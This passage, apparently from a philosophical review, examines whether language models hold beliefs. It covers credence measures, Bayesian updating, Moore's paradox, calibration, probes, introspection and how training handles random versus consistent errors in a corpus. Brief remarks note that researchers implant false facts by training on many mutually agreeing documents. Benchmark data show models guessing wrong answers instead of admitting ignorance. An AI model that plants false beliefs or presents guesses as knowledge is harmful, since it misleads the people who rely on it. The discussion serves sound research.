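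If Hofweber and colleagues are right, the models most likely to have beliefs are those trained to give good answers. But by Wagner and Abend's reasoning, such a model should put nearly all its probability on "Yes" whenever yes is the better answer, so the ratio would be close to 1 whether the model's credence was 0.6 or 0.99. A model that has only been pretrained spreads its probabilities more widely, but they describe the corpus, and the model may have no beliefs for them to measure. Actual post-training is less thorough than this ideal, so the ratio may still carry some information about credence, but we cannot assume that the ratio is itself a credence.

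### How models respond to evidence

Even if no single number is a model's degree of belief, the model's answers might still change with evidence as a believer's would. In Bayesian epistemology, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities, supporting evidence should raise a degree of belief, conflicting evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged.

The researchers behind *From Evidence to Belief* tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, against these rules on science questions, trivia and school mathematics. They measured confidence by asking the model for a figure, by reading token probabilities and by sampling repeatedly. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions, with the accuracy from the runs in which it stated its confidence:

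| Evidence | Stated confidence | Token probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.62 | 73% |
| Supporting | 0.99 | 0.80 | 92% |
| Conflicting | 0.88 | 0.65 | 68% |
| Supporting, with some conflicting sentences added | 0.98 | 0.81 | 91% |
| Irrelevant | 0.86 | 0.57 | 70% |
| The right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.90 | 0.83 | 88% |

Supporting evidence raised both stated confidence and token probability, as expected. Conflicting evidence lowered stated confidence but slightly raised token probability, so the two cannot both measure the same credence. Token probability was also higher after a lucky guess than after proper evidence. In a separate test, both models stated higher confidence when the evidence was stronger, for example when it came from a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, but their token probabilities did not rise consistently. Stated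 confidence therefore behaved more like a credence, as we would expect from Wagner and Abend's argument.

Irrelevant evidence lowered GPT-4o's confidence on both measures, but with 200 questions, the drop in its accuracy from 73 to 70 percent could easily be chance. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions fell much further, from 67 to 53 percent. Passages from an unrelated subject distracted the models less than passages from the same field, so the models may have had trouble recognising irrelevant passages that looked relevant.

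The results for conflicting evidence are harder to interpret because the researchers measured a model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and the answer could change. When they gave GPT-3.5 incorrect working for mathematics problems, its token probability rose from 0.22 to 0.74 while its accuracy fell from 10 to 3 percent. GPT-3.5 may have accepted the working and become confident of the wrong answer it led to, as a trusting person might, so this may not be the gross violation of Bayes' rule that it looks like. A fair test has to track the model's credence in one particular answer.

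Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models revise probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. They invented classes of proteins and experiments for telling them apart, so that a model could not have memorised the answers. They gave each model starting probabilities for the classes and the results of experiments, then compared its revised probabilities with the correct ones. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke the rule. Recent models that reasoned first computed the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler cases. When these models could also run code, they came close even where no exact formula exists.

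Filbry and colleagues also looked for sets of probabilities that would let a bookmaker profit whatever happened. For example, if someone gives a candidate a 0.6 chance of winning and a 0.5 chance of not winning, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for one that returns a dollar otherwise. If she bought both, she would pay $1.10 for a certain return of $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and it is possible only if the probabilities break the basic rules of probability. The researchers asked models related questions about future events, both in separate chats and within one chat. Separate chats are the harder test because the model cannot look back at its earlier answers. They are also the more important test for belief, since a person's beliefs normally outlast a conversation.

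A short program can use Bayes' rule to calculate a credence about proteins without believing anything about them. It matters whether the calculated credence affects what the model does next, and the evidence on that is less favourable. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models that had to work out an opponent's strategy over repeated games. Their updates became less Bayesian as the games went on, both in what they said and in their internal states.

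Drift can also occur without new evidence. Someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, and has no reason to wait, should be more confident already. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that the language models of the time violated a mathematical version of this requirement.

### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, yet nobody can sensibly assert the whole sentence. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half denies the belief that the first half conveyed. If a model's statements express beliefs, the model should be sensitive to this connection between assertion and belief.

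Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 recent models, most of them small or medium-sized. They made sentences from 200 simple statements, attributed them to a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than coherent sentences and more often than plain contradictions. People rank the three kinds of sentence in the same order.

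Rewording the sentence made little difference, but changing what Robin was doing made a large one, so the models were not just reacting to a familiar string of words. When Robin was reading "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adding her own comment, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points for models that reasoned first and 40 points for models that did not. For a coherent sentence, it rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most of the models responded to the difference between reading a sentence aloud and vouching for it.

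Zheng and colleagues then examined whether the models reached these judgements by thinking about what Robin believed. They described 12 situations and asked what Robin would be likely to say in each. Separately, they gave the models her sentence and asked which situations she might be in. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is true, but a feeling makes her believe the opposite. Many models answered that she would not say Moore's kind of sentence there, but when given the sentence, they treated that situation as a likely explanation. When the models reasoned first, the models in each family accepted between 27 and 58 percent of the situations their own answers had ruled out.

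The models' written reasoning suggested a different method. When the sentence appeared without further context, the models rejected it by citing a rule in 70 percent of the reasoning texts. They either named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

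This conclusion is plausible, although a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. But it tells us little about whether models have beliefs, because every question was about Robin. A philosophy student who has beliefs might cite the same rule and make the same mistakes about Robin. A more revealing test would check whether a model that tells a user to bake a cake at 350°F also denies, when asked another way, that this is the right temperature.

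### What else a belief needs

On a traditional view called the Lockean thesis, believing something means having a high enough credence in it. Hannes Leitgeb has defended a stricter condition, on which the credence must also stay high when the believer supposes anything else she does not reject. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is less stable because the model has not ruled out an incompatible claim.

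They turned this into a score for each belief. Of the other statements the model does not reject, the score is the share that leave the belief above the threshold when the model takes them as given. If a model does not reject 20 other statements, and its belief that cakes bake at 350°F stays above the threshold for 17 of them, the score is 0.85. To estimate the score, they trained probes (classifiers that read a property off a model's internal states) to sort statements into true, false and neither, then applied the probes to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

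Across 12 models and three subjects, a statement's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in stability. Stability also helped to predict behaviour. When Dies and colleagues compared beliefs with similar probabilities and repeatedly challenged the models about them, the less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The method depends on how well the probes work, and a probe's output is not obviously the model's own credence, but the result is good evidence that beliefs with the same probability can be very different states.

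Stability is one of several features of belief that a single distribution cannot show. If a model believes that cakes bake at 350°F, it should accept that they bake at about 180°C and reject the claim that a 350°F oven is too cool for baking. It should become less confident if a reliable cook reports that the cake came out raw, but not if someone mentions the price of flour. And it should use the figure when it plans a meal or controls an oven, not only when someone asks for it. A model could meet these conditions to different degrees for different subjects, so it may have something close to a belief about baking but not about a councillor's birthday.

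Krzanowski and Lipińska would not accept this as belief, because they think assent requires a mind. Interpretationists, who explain belief by what it does, would require little more. Neither side should expect these conditions to separate true beliefs from false ones. If the recipes a model was trained on all gave the same wrong temperature, 450°F, the model could still meet most of the conditions for believing it. Researchers who implant false facts in models use similar tests to check whether the implant has worked.

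## Whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong

A cook who can sense which of her beliefs are shaky knows to look up the soufflé recipe but not the cake recipe. Hila argues that language models lack reflective knowledge, but he assumes that they have no such sense. Experiments mostly count against this assumption, though there are reasons to think that a model is worst at recognising the errors it learned from its corpus.

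### Calibration to the corpus and to the truth

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 percent of the days when she gives a 70 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. We can check a language model's calibration by grouping its answers by the probability it gave them, then comparing that probability with the share of answers in each group that are right.

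Suppose a model has learned the frequencies in its corpus perfectly and answers 1,000 questions. The last two columns show two ways the world might be.

| Probability of the model's answer | Questions | Documents that agree with it | True answers if the corpus is a good guide | True answers if many documents copied a faulty manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 200 | 60% | 120 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
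| 0.80 | 300 | 80% | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| 0.95 | 500 | 95% | 475 (95%) | 300 (60%) |

The model is calibrated to the corpus in both cases, because its probabilities match the share of documents that agree with its answers. Pretraining pushes a model toward this calibration because it minimizes the loss. The model is calibrated to the truth only in the first case. In the second, the manual supplied 175 wrong answers, and the model's most confident answers are no more reliable than its least confident ones. Only answers from another source could reveal the problem.

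Researchers use such answers when they calibrate a model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice trivia questions and found that its raw probabilities were much too extreme. Using 1,000 questions with known answers, they found that its probabilities best matched its success rate at a temperature of 4.1. In a choice between two answers, that temperature turns a raw probability of 0.99 into about 0.75.

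A model can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. We also need to know how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

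GPT-4o scored 0.90. Changing the temperature does not change how the answers rank, so the raw probabilities already contained this information. This is good evidence against Hila's assumption, at least for trivia.

### Judging statements and producing them

If a model can separate right answers from wrong ones so well, it may seem odd that it produces wrong ones at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's errors in producing statements are tied to its errors in judging them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. They turn the model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. In the simplest case, with V valid statements,

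error rate in producing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

For example, suppose a model has to state the birthday of a woman who never appears in its corpus. Of the 365 possible dates, one is right and 364 are wrong. With no evidence to favor any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so its error rate in judging is 0.5. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The formula implies an error rate in producing answers of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 363 in 364. The actual rate is 364 in 365.

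Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave these statements too much or too little probability overall could lower its loss by rescaling those probabilities. A pretrained model that made no errors would therefore have to be badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that makes no errors, such as a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know", but such a program would be very bad at predicting text.

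The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the text to raise the error rate further, but they do not model this formally. They also mention that some people define a hallucination as a statement with no grounding in the training text, rather than as a plausible falsehood. If the text has no errors, every false statement of fact also lacks grounding. But if its recipes wrongly list 450°F, "Bake the cake at 450°F" is both grounded and false. A model could learn to judge perfectly which statements fit that text and still give the wrong temperature.

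### Why models guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline when its confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Guessing an unknown birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, which is better than the zero for declining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit. Developers who try to raise their models' scores on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

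Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if c is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model with a 0.8 chance of being right should expect to lose a point by answering, while one with a 0.95 chance should expect to gain half a point.

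This would reward a model for acting on its confidence but would not make the confidence accurate. In the example of the faulty manual, the model would answer all 500 questions on which its confidence is 0.95. Since only 60 percent of those answers are true, it would lose an average of three points per question.

Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. The AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, reported the November figure below in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the others in an October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

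| Model | Developer | Date | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October 2026 | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the remaining 400, a model with a guessing rate of 59 percent would answer 236 wrongly and decline 164, while one with a rate of 4 percent would answer 16 wrongly and decline 384.

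These differences do not simply reflect how much the models know. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest guessing rate in the table, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1 percent. Any model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question. How often a model guesses therefore seems to depend heavily on how developers train it, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument. But the rates don't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra was confident in its wrong answers.

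This difference matters to an externalist because a model that ignores evidence against its answer, like Goldman's Jones, may not know the answer even if it is correct.

### What a model contains, uses and can report

A model that guesses may still hold information suggesting that its guess is wrong. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes between information a system contains, information it uses when it keeps or abandons a conclusion, and information it can access when it assesses its own conclusions. A model could contain useful information about its errors without using it, or use it without being able to report it.

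In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let small open models answer questions freely, then trained probes on the models' internal states to predict which answers were right. The probes worked best on the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table shows how well three methods separated Mistral-7B-Instruct's right answers from its wrong ones, using the same scale from 0.5 to 1 as before.

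| Method | Trivia | Pronoun reference | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer was true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The model therefore contained more information about its errors than its own verdicts showed. On the pronoun questions, those verdicts were less accurate than chance. Orgad and colleagues also generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On some kinds of question that the model usually got wrong, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points.

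To train their probes, Orgad and colleagues marked each of the model's answers right or wrong using an answer key that the model did not have. If the key had listed 450°F as the right temperature for a cake, the probes would have learned to treat that answer as correct. A successful probe therefore shows that people with outside information can detect a model's errors from its internal states, but it does not show that the model can do so itself.

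Probes trained on one kind of question also rarely did better than token probabilities on another kind, though they transferred somewhat between tasks that needed similar skills. This suggests that models have no single internal sign of truth that they could learn to check.

Probes of a model's internal state scored between 0.84 and 0.90, depending on the model, at detecting when it gave more than ten different answers to a repeated trivia question. They scored only between 0.59 and 0.67 at detecting when it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. We expect a corpus that repeats a falsehood to produce such consistent errors, although a model may repeat a mistake for other reasons.

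Models also use some of this information to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 questions, then asked the questions again with an option to decline. The lower its confidence had been, the more likely it was to decline. Confidence predicted whether it would decline about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. GPT-4o was about equally likely to answer or decline when its calibrated confidence was 77 percent.

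The model did not use its confidence very well, however. When it could decline to answer, its wrong answers fell from 363 to 134, but its right answers also fell, from 637 to 300. Only 69 percent of the answers it still gave were right. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well enough that it would have done much better by declining the questions it was least confident about. The instructions may have contributed, since they included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

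To test whether confidence causes a model to answer, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal states of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They computed the average difference between its states on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions. It declined 66.5 percent of them when its states were pushed furthest toward low confidence, and 7 percent when they were pushed furthest toward high confidence. The difference may partly represent the choice to decline, because the researchers sorted the questions by how much more confident the model was in its best answer than in declining. They attributed about two thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from declining to answering.

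Confidence also affects whether a model keeps an answer when someone disagrees. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They told it what another model had supposedly answered and how often that model was right. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it usually changed its answer after contrary advice if its confidence was below a certain level and kept it if its confidence was above that level.

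That level was much too high. If an adviser is right 70 percent of the time, then by Bayes' rule Gemma should switch only when its confidence is below 0.7, but it still switched half the time at 0.96. An adviser who is right half the time on questions with two options provides no information, yet Gemma usually kept its answer against this adviser only when its confidence exceeded 0.77. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, contrary advice changed Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Seeing its own earlier answer also raised its confidence, although this added no new information. So a model may keep an answer because it has good information, or merely because it can see that it gave that answer before.

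The evidence that models can report their internal states is weaker. A model can imitate human introspection without examining its own states, so Lindsey (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) changed models' internal states and checked whether their reports changed too. For example, to inject the idea of bread, Lindsey recorded a model's state just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average state for other words. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's state while asking whether it noticed an injected thought.

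The model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, so it could not infer the thought from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, succeeded about 20 percent of the time with the best settings. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. Lindsey concludes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". A lack of training probably causes some of these failures. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa found that a little extra training let models detect such injections with up to 95.5 percent accuracy.

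Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer than the one on noticing injected ideas to testing whether a model can notice a doubtful answer. Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a conversation as if Claude had written it, and Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the idea of bread into Claude's earlier internal state, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its judgement therefore depended on its internal state. If training has given a model a false belief, an answer based on that belief may likewise look right when the model compares it with its internal state.

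### When a model should override its own doubts

Agolli argues that a model can become less accurate by giving up conclusions it judges to be unjustified, even if its judgements about its own conclusions are usually right.

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, discovers a security flaw in software by sound reasoning. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, but does not point out a mistake. The agent accepts the warning when assessing its own work, yet still believes the flaw exists. Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified.

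The best argument for giving up the belief is that the agent can't tell which warnings are misleading. If most warnings are correct, it will do better by always deferring to them. But Agolli thinks the agent might have an internal signal that affects which conclusions it keeps and that it cannot use when assessing itself.

Agolli considers 1,000 conclusions that each received a warning. The warning is accurate for the 900 that were based on unsound reasoning and misleading for the 100 that were based on sound reasoning. The signal is present for 95 percent of the sound conclusions and 5 percent of the unsound ones. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping an unsound one, and gets nothing for giving up a conclusion.

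| Policy | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up every conclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep every conclusion | 100 | 900 | −800 |

Suppose the self-assessment has some information of its own, perhaps from an imperfect check of the reasoning. In Agolli's version, it correctly classifies 920 of the 1,000 conclusions as sound or unsound. But it rejects 101 of the 140 conclusions that the agent keeps because of the signal, and 57 of those 101 are sound. If the agent gave up every conclusion that its self-assessment rejected, it would lose more sound conclusions than unsound ones, and its score would fall from 50 to 37.

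The self-assessment's objections are still useful. Only one of the 39 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment approves is unsound, compared with 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects. If a reliable check deducts 0.2 points, it is worth checking the 101 before reporting them, but not the 39. Agolli therefore recommends investigating a conclusion after a negative self-assessment rather than automatically withdrawing it.

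The result depends on the numbers. With these rewards and this share of accurate warnings, the signal must be more than nine times as likely to accompany sound reasoning as unsound reasoning, and in the example it is 19 times as likely. If it accompanied 11 percent of the unsound conclusions instead of 5 percent, the agent would keep 99 of them and score −4, so it would do better to defer. It would also do better to defer if keeping an unsound conclusion lost more than about 2.1 times what keeping a sound one gained, as might happen with a drug dose. Agolli also had to choose how the signal overlaps with the self-assessment's information, and to assume that the self-assessment approves a conclusion when it seems more likely than not to be sound.

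Agolli acknowledges that no study has shown that a current system works this way. The probes and confidence measures track whether answers are correct, while the example requires a signal that tracks whether the reasoning was sound. It is also unclear whether self-assessment is cut off from the information that guides behaviour. Kumaran and colleagues found that the confidence models stated in words also predicted when they would decline to answer, although it distinguished right from wrong answers less well than their calibrated probabilities did.

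Agolli's example also assumes, for simplicity, that sound conclusions are true and unsound ones false, which limits what it can tell us about errors in a corpus. Agolli calls reasoning "sound" if it responds competently to the available information, even when that information is misleading. A model that wrongly concludes that cakes bake at 450°F because thousands of recipes all give that temperature has reasoned soundly in this sense. Its internal signal would probably be strong and its self-assessment favourable, so there would be no conflict between them to prompt a check.

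## How training treats scattered errors and consistent errors

Suppose 101 food writers each answer a baking question that has two possible answers, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right. If they work independently, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all copy one writer, the majority is right only when that writer is, which is 60 percent of the time.

A language model trained on the writers' answers learns how many writers gave each answer. The table compares four groups of 101 writers, assuming that the model matches the frequencies in its corpus exactly.

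| How the writers got their answers | Average probability of the likeliest answer | Likeliest answer is right | Sampled answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 worked independently | 0.60 | 98% | 60% |
| 21 gave one writer's answer, 80 worked independently | 0.63 | 71% | 60% |
| 51 gave one writer's answer, 50 worked independently | 0.76 | 60% | 60% |
| All 101 gave one writer's answer | 1.00 | 60% | 60% |

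When about a fifth of the 101 writers copy the same answer, the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 71 percent. When 51 of them do, they decide the majority answer on every question.

The last column never changes because sampling an answer at random amounts to picking a writer at random. Only a model that gives its most likely answer gains from the vote. If 60 percent of the writers got a question right, the model answers it correctly 60 percent of the time at a temperature of 1, 69 percent at 0.5 and 98 percent at 0.1. An externalist who identifies the model's belief with its most likely answer can credit it with the full 98 percent at any temperature.

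As with the faulty manual, the model's probabilities match the corpus but not the truth. Its most likely answers have an average probability of 0.60 in the top row, where 98 percent of them are right, and 1.00 in the bottom row, where only 60 percent are right.

### When a model outperforms its sources

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model sampled without adjusting the temperature can't score higher than its best source, provided that all the sources answer the same questions equally often. The distribution with the lowest training loss is then the average of the sources' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. At a low enough temperature, the model can score higher than every source, but only if its most likely answers do.

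Zhang and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character in records of online chess games, using only players rated below a certain level. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature near zero, where a model almost always picks the continuation it rates most likely. For the first model, that is a 500-point lead over the best players in its training data, enough to expect a score of about 95 percent against them. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one serious blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so the most common move avoids many of the blunders. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it was trained on, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of diversity in the games.

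If there are more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common without a majority. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by 100 simulated writers about fictional people and places. Each writer was right about only 20 percent of the facts and made random errors on the rest. On a typical fact, about 20 writers gave the true answer and the other 80 were split among many false ones. The model's most likely answers were right more than 80 percent of the time, while its sampled answers were right close to 20 percent of the time.

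Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share the same misconceptions, so their errors don't cancel out. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 900 of 1,000 people wrongly believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and the other 100 are bakers who know the right temperature is 350°F. If everyone writes one recipe, 900 recipes give 450°F and 100 give 350°F. But if each baker writes 20 recipes and only one in ten of the others writes one, 2,000 recipes give 350°F and 90 give 450°F.

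Hila claims that a model's performance is only as good as its data. This is therefore wrong if it means that a model cannot be more accurate than the individual documents it learned from. It may still hold for the documents taken together, since in each of these cases they contained enough information to find the right answer.

### Worlds that would produce the same corpus

No method of counting or weighing documents can correct an error if the corpus would have been the same without it. Suppose every text about the town councillor says that she was born on 3 May, because every writer relied on the town register. In one possible world, W1, she was born on 3 May and the clerk recorded it correctly. In another, W2, she was born on 8 May and the clerk wrote a 3 by mistake. Call the corpus D. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two worlds after reading it:

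P(W1 | D) / P(W2 | D) = [P(D | W1) / P(D | W2)] × [P(W1) / P(W2)]

Both worlds would have produced the same texts, so P(D | W1) = P(D | W2) and the first fraction on the right is 1. The odds therefore remain equal to the prior odds, meaning the odds before reading the texts. If clerks make this kind of slip once in a thousand entries, the odds are 999 to 1 in favour of 3 May, whether ten or ten thousand pages copied the register.

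A reader can still be confident, since 999 to 1 is excellent odds, but her confidence has to rest on something other than the number of pages, such as what she knows about registers. If D is only the pages about the councillor, the rest of a model's corpus can provide that kind of background. If D is the whole corpus, the prior can only come from whatever the network's design and training procedure favour before it has processed any text.

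Most falsehoods, unlike the councillor's birthday, conflict with something else that people have written. Suppose all the recipes in a corpus give 450°F, and a reader starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that they are right and haven't all copied a misprint. She then finds ten complaints from people who followed the recipes and got cakes that were burnt outside and raw inside. If each complaint is three times as likely when the recipes are wrong, ten independent complaints multiply the odds that they are wrong by 3 to the power of 10, or about 59,000, which makes those odds about 59 to 1. But if one person posted the same complaint ten times, the factor is only 3, and the odds are still more than 300 to 1 that the recipes are right.

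So the argument about indistinguishable worlds applies only to errors that leave no trace elsewhere in the training data. These might include a wrong date that nothing else depends on, or a wrong drug dose if nobody has published what happened to the patients. A wrong temperature for baking cakes would not be included, because it has too many consequences.

However, Bayes' rule describes what an ideal reader would conclude, and the training loss doesn't require a network to reason this way. A network can get a low loss by predicting 450 in recipes and burnt cakes in complaints, without connecting the two.

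### Problems solved both rightly and wrongly

Krestnikov tested whether training itself favours true answers over false ones. He trained small transformers, the standard type of language model, from scratch on school mathematics. Each of 5,000 problems appeared twice in the main corpora, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one in the same format.

He varied the kind of error in the wrong solutions. In one corpus the errors were random, so that 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, they followed one false rule for each type of problem. For instance, every wrong solution that multiplied out a bracket might use a(b + c) = ab + c, which fails to multiply c by a.

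The usual way to score such a model is to compare the probability of the right solution with that of one wrong solution. This can show a preference for the truth where there is none. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the right answer and divides the other half equally among ten wrong ones. The right answer then beats any single rival by 0.5 to 0.05, though the model favours truth and falsehood equally. Krestnikov therefore compared the right answer with every wrong answer that his program could have generated for the problem:

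share = P(right) / [P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong answers]

A model that simply matches the frequencies in the corpus scores exactly 50 percent, however many forms the errors take.

Training moved some probability away from random errors but none away from consistent ones. With random errors, the right answer's share of the probability was 59.0 percent in a model with 86 million parameters. The old method of comparing pairs scored the right answer higher 87.4 percent of the time for the same model, which overstates its advantage about fourfold. A separate corpus with a different problem generator gave a share of 59.4 percent. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8 percent in a model of the same size, or 49.3 percent when Krestnikov counted only problems whose right and wrong solutions had the same length.

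In a third kind of corpus, the errors looked random but were predictable. The program added one of ten fixed amounts to a product, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which. If that digit was 3, for example, the product might always be too large by 7. Krestnikov trained larger models on this and the other kinds of error, then tested them on new problems. The table gives the right answer's share, again for solutions of equal length.

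| Errors in the corpus | 418 million parameters | 474 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Chosen by one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The pattern holds at every size. When the errors followed a rule that is harder to learn, based on the sum of two or three digits, the share was between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. So varied errors can still escape the filter if the model can learn to predict them from the problem.

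The figures of 43 to 45 percent do not show that the models preferred the false answers. In the 474-million-parameter model, the right answer had 65 percent of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Its share fell below half because the model also gave some probability to other possible errors. Krestnikov could not tell whether the model had shifted toward the false system or was just less confident in the right answer.

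Training favored the right answer over only one of the consistent errors Krestnikov built, a false rule that added the same fixed amount to the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct. The right answer's share was 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception, so it remains unclear which consistent errors training leaves uncorrected.

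He also withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper:

- *Training filters errors more strongly when they take more information to describe.* Two experiments had seemed to support this. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the score from 47 to 79 percent when he compared pairs, but the corrected share went from 47.9 to 47.8 percent.
- *Models slightly prefer consistent errors to the truth.* The false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.
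- *Models of every size favour the truth over random errors.* In the main experiment, the corrected share was below 50 percent in all the models smaller than 86 million parameters, although on the separate corpus it was above 50 percent from 12 million.

The first claim was the most ambitious, because it would have explained why training favours the truth. A network that has to fit a lot of text into limited space should need less of it to store one rule than thousands of unrelated mistakes. The paper's title still calls truth a "compression artifact", but Krestnikov now treats compression as his motivation for the work, not something he measured.

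A preference of five to nine percentage points is modest, and in practice it may matter more which answer is most likely. When the 86-million-parameter models had to write out their likeliest solutions to 500 problems, those trained on random errors solved 52.8 percent and those trained on consistent errors solved 35.5 percent. This gap is larger than the difference in probability would suggest, partly because random errors are split among many wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most likely one without having a majority. In a corpus with four random errors for every right solution, the right answer's share was still 36 percent, compared with the 20 percent its frequency would predict.

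Consistent errors get no such penalty. When 60 percent of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false answer in 72 percent of pairs, and the figure rose to 90 percent when 80 percent of them did. People who implant false facts in a model use this by training it on many documents that agree with one another.

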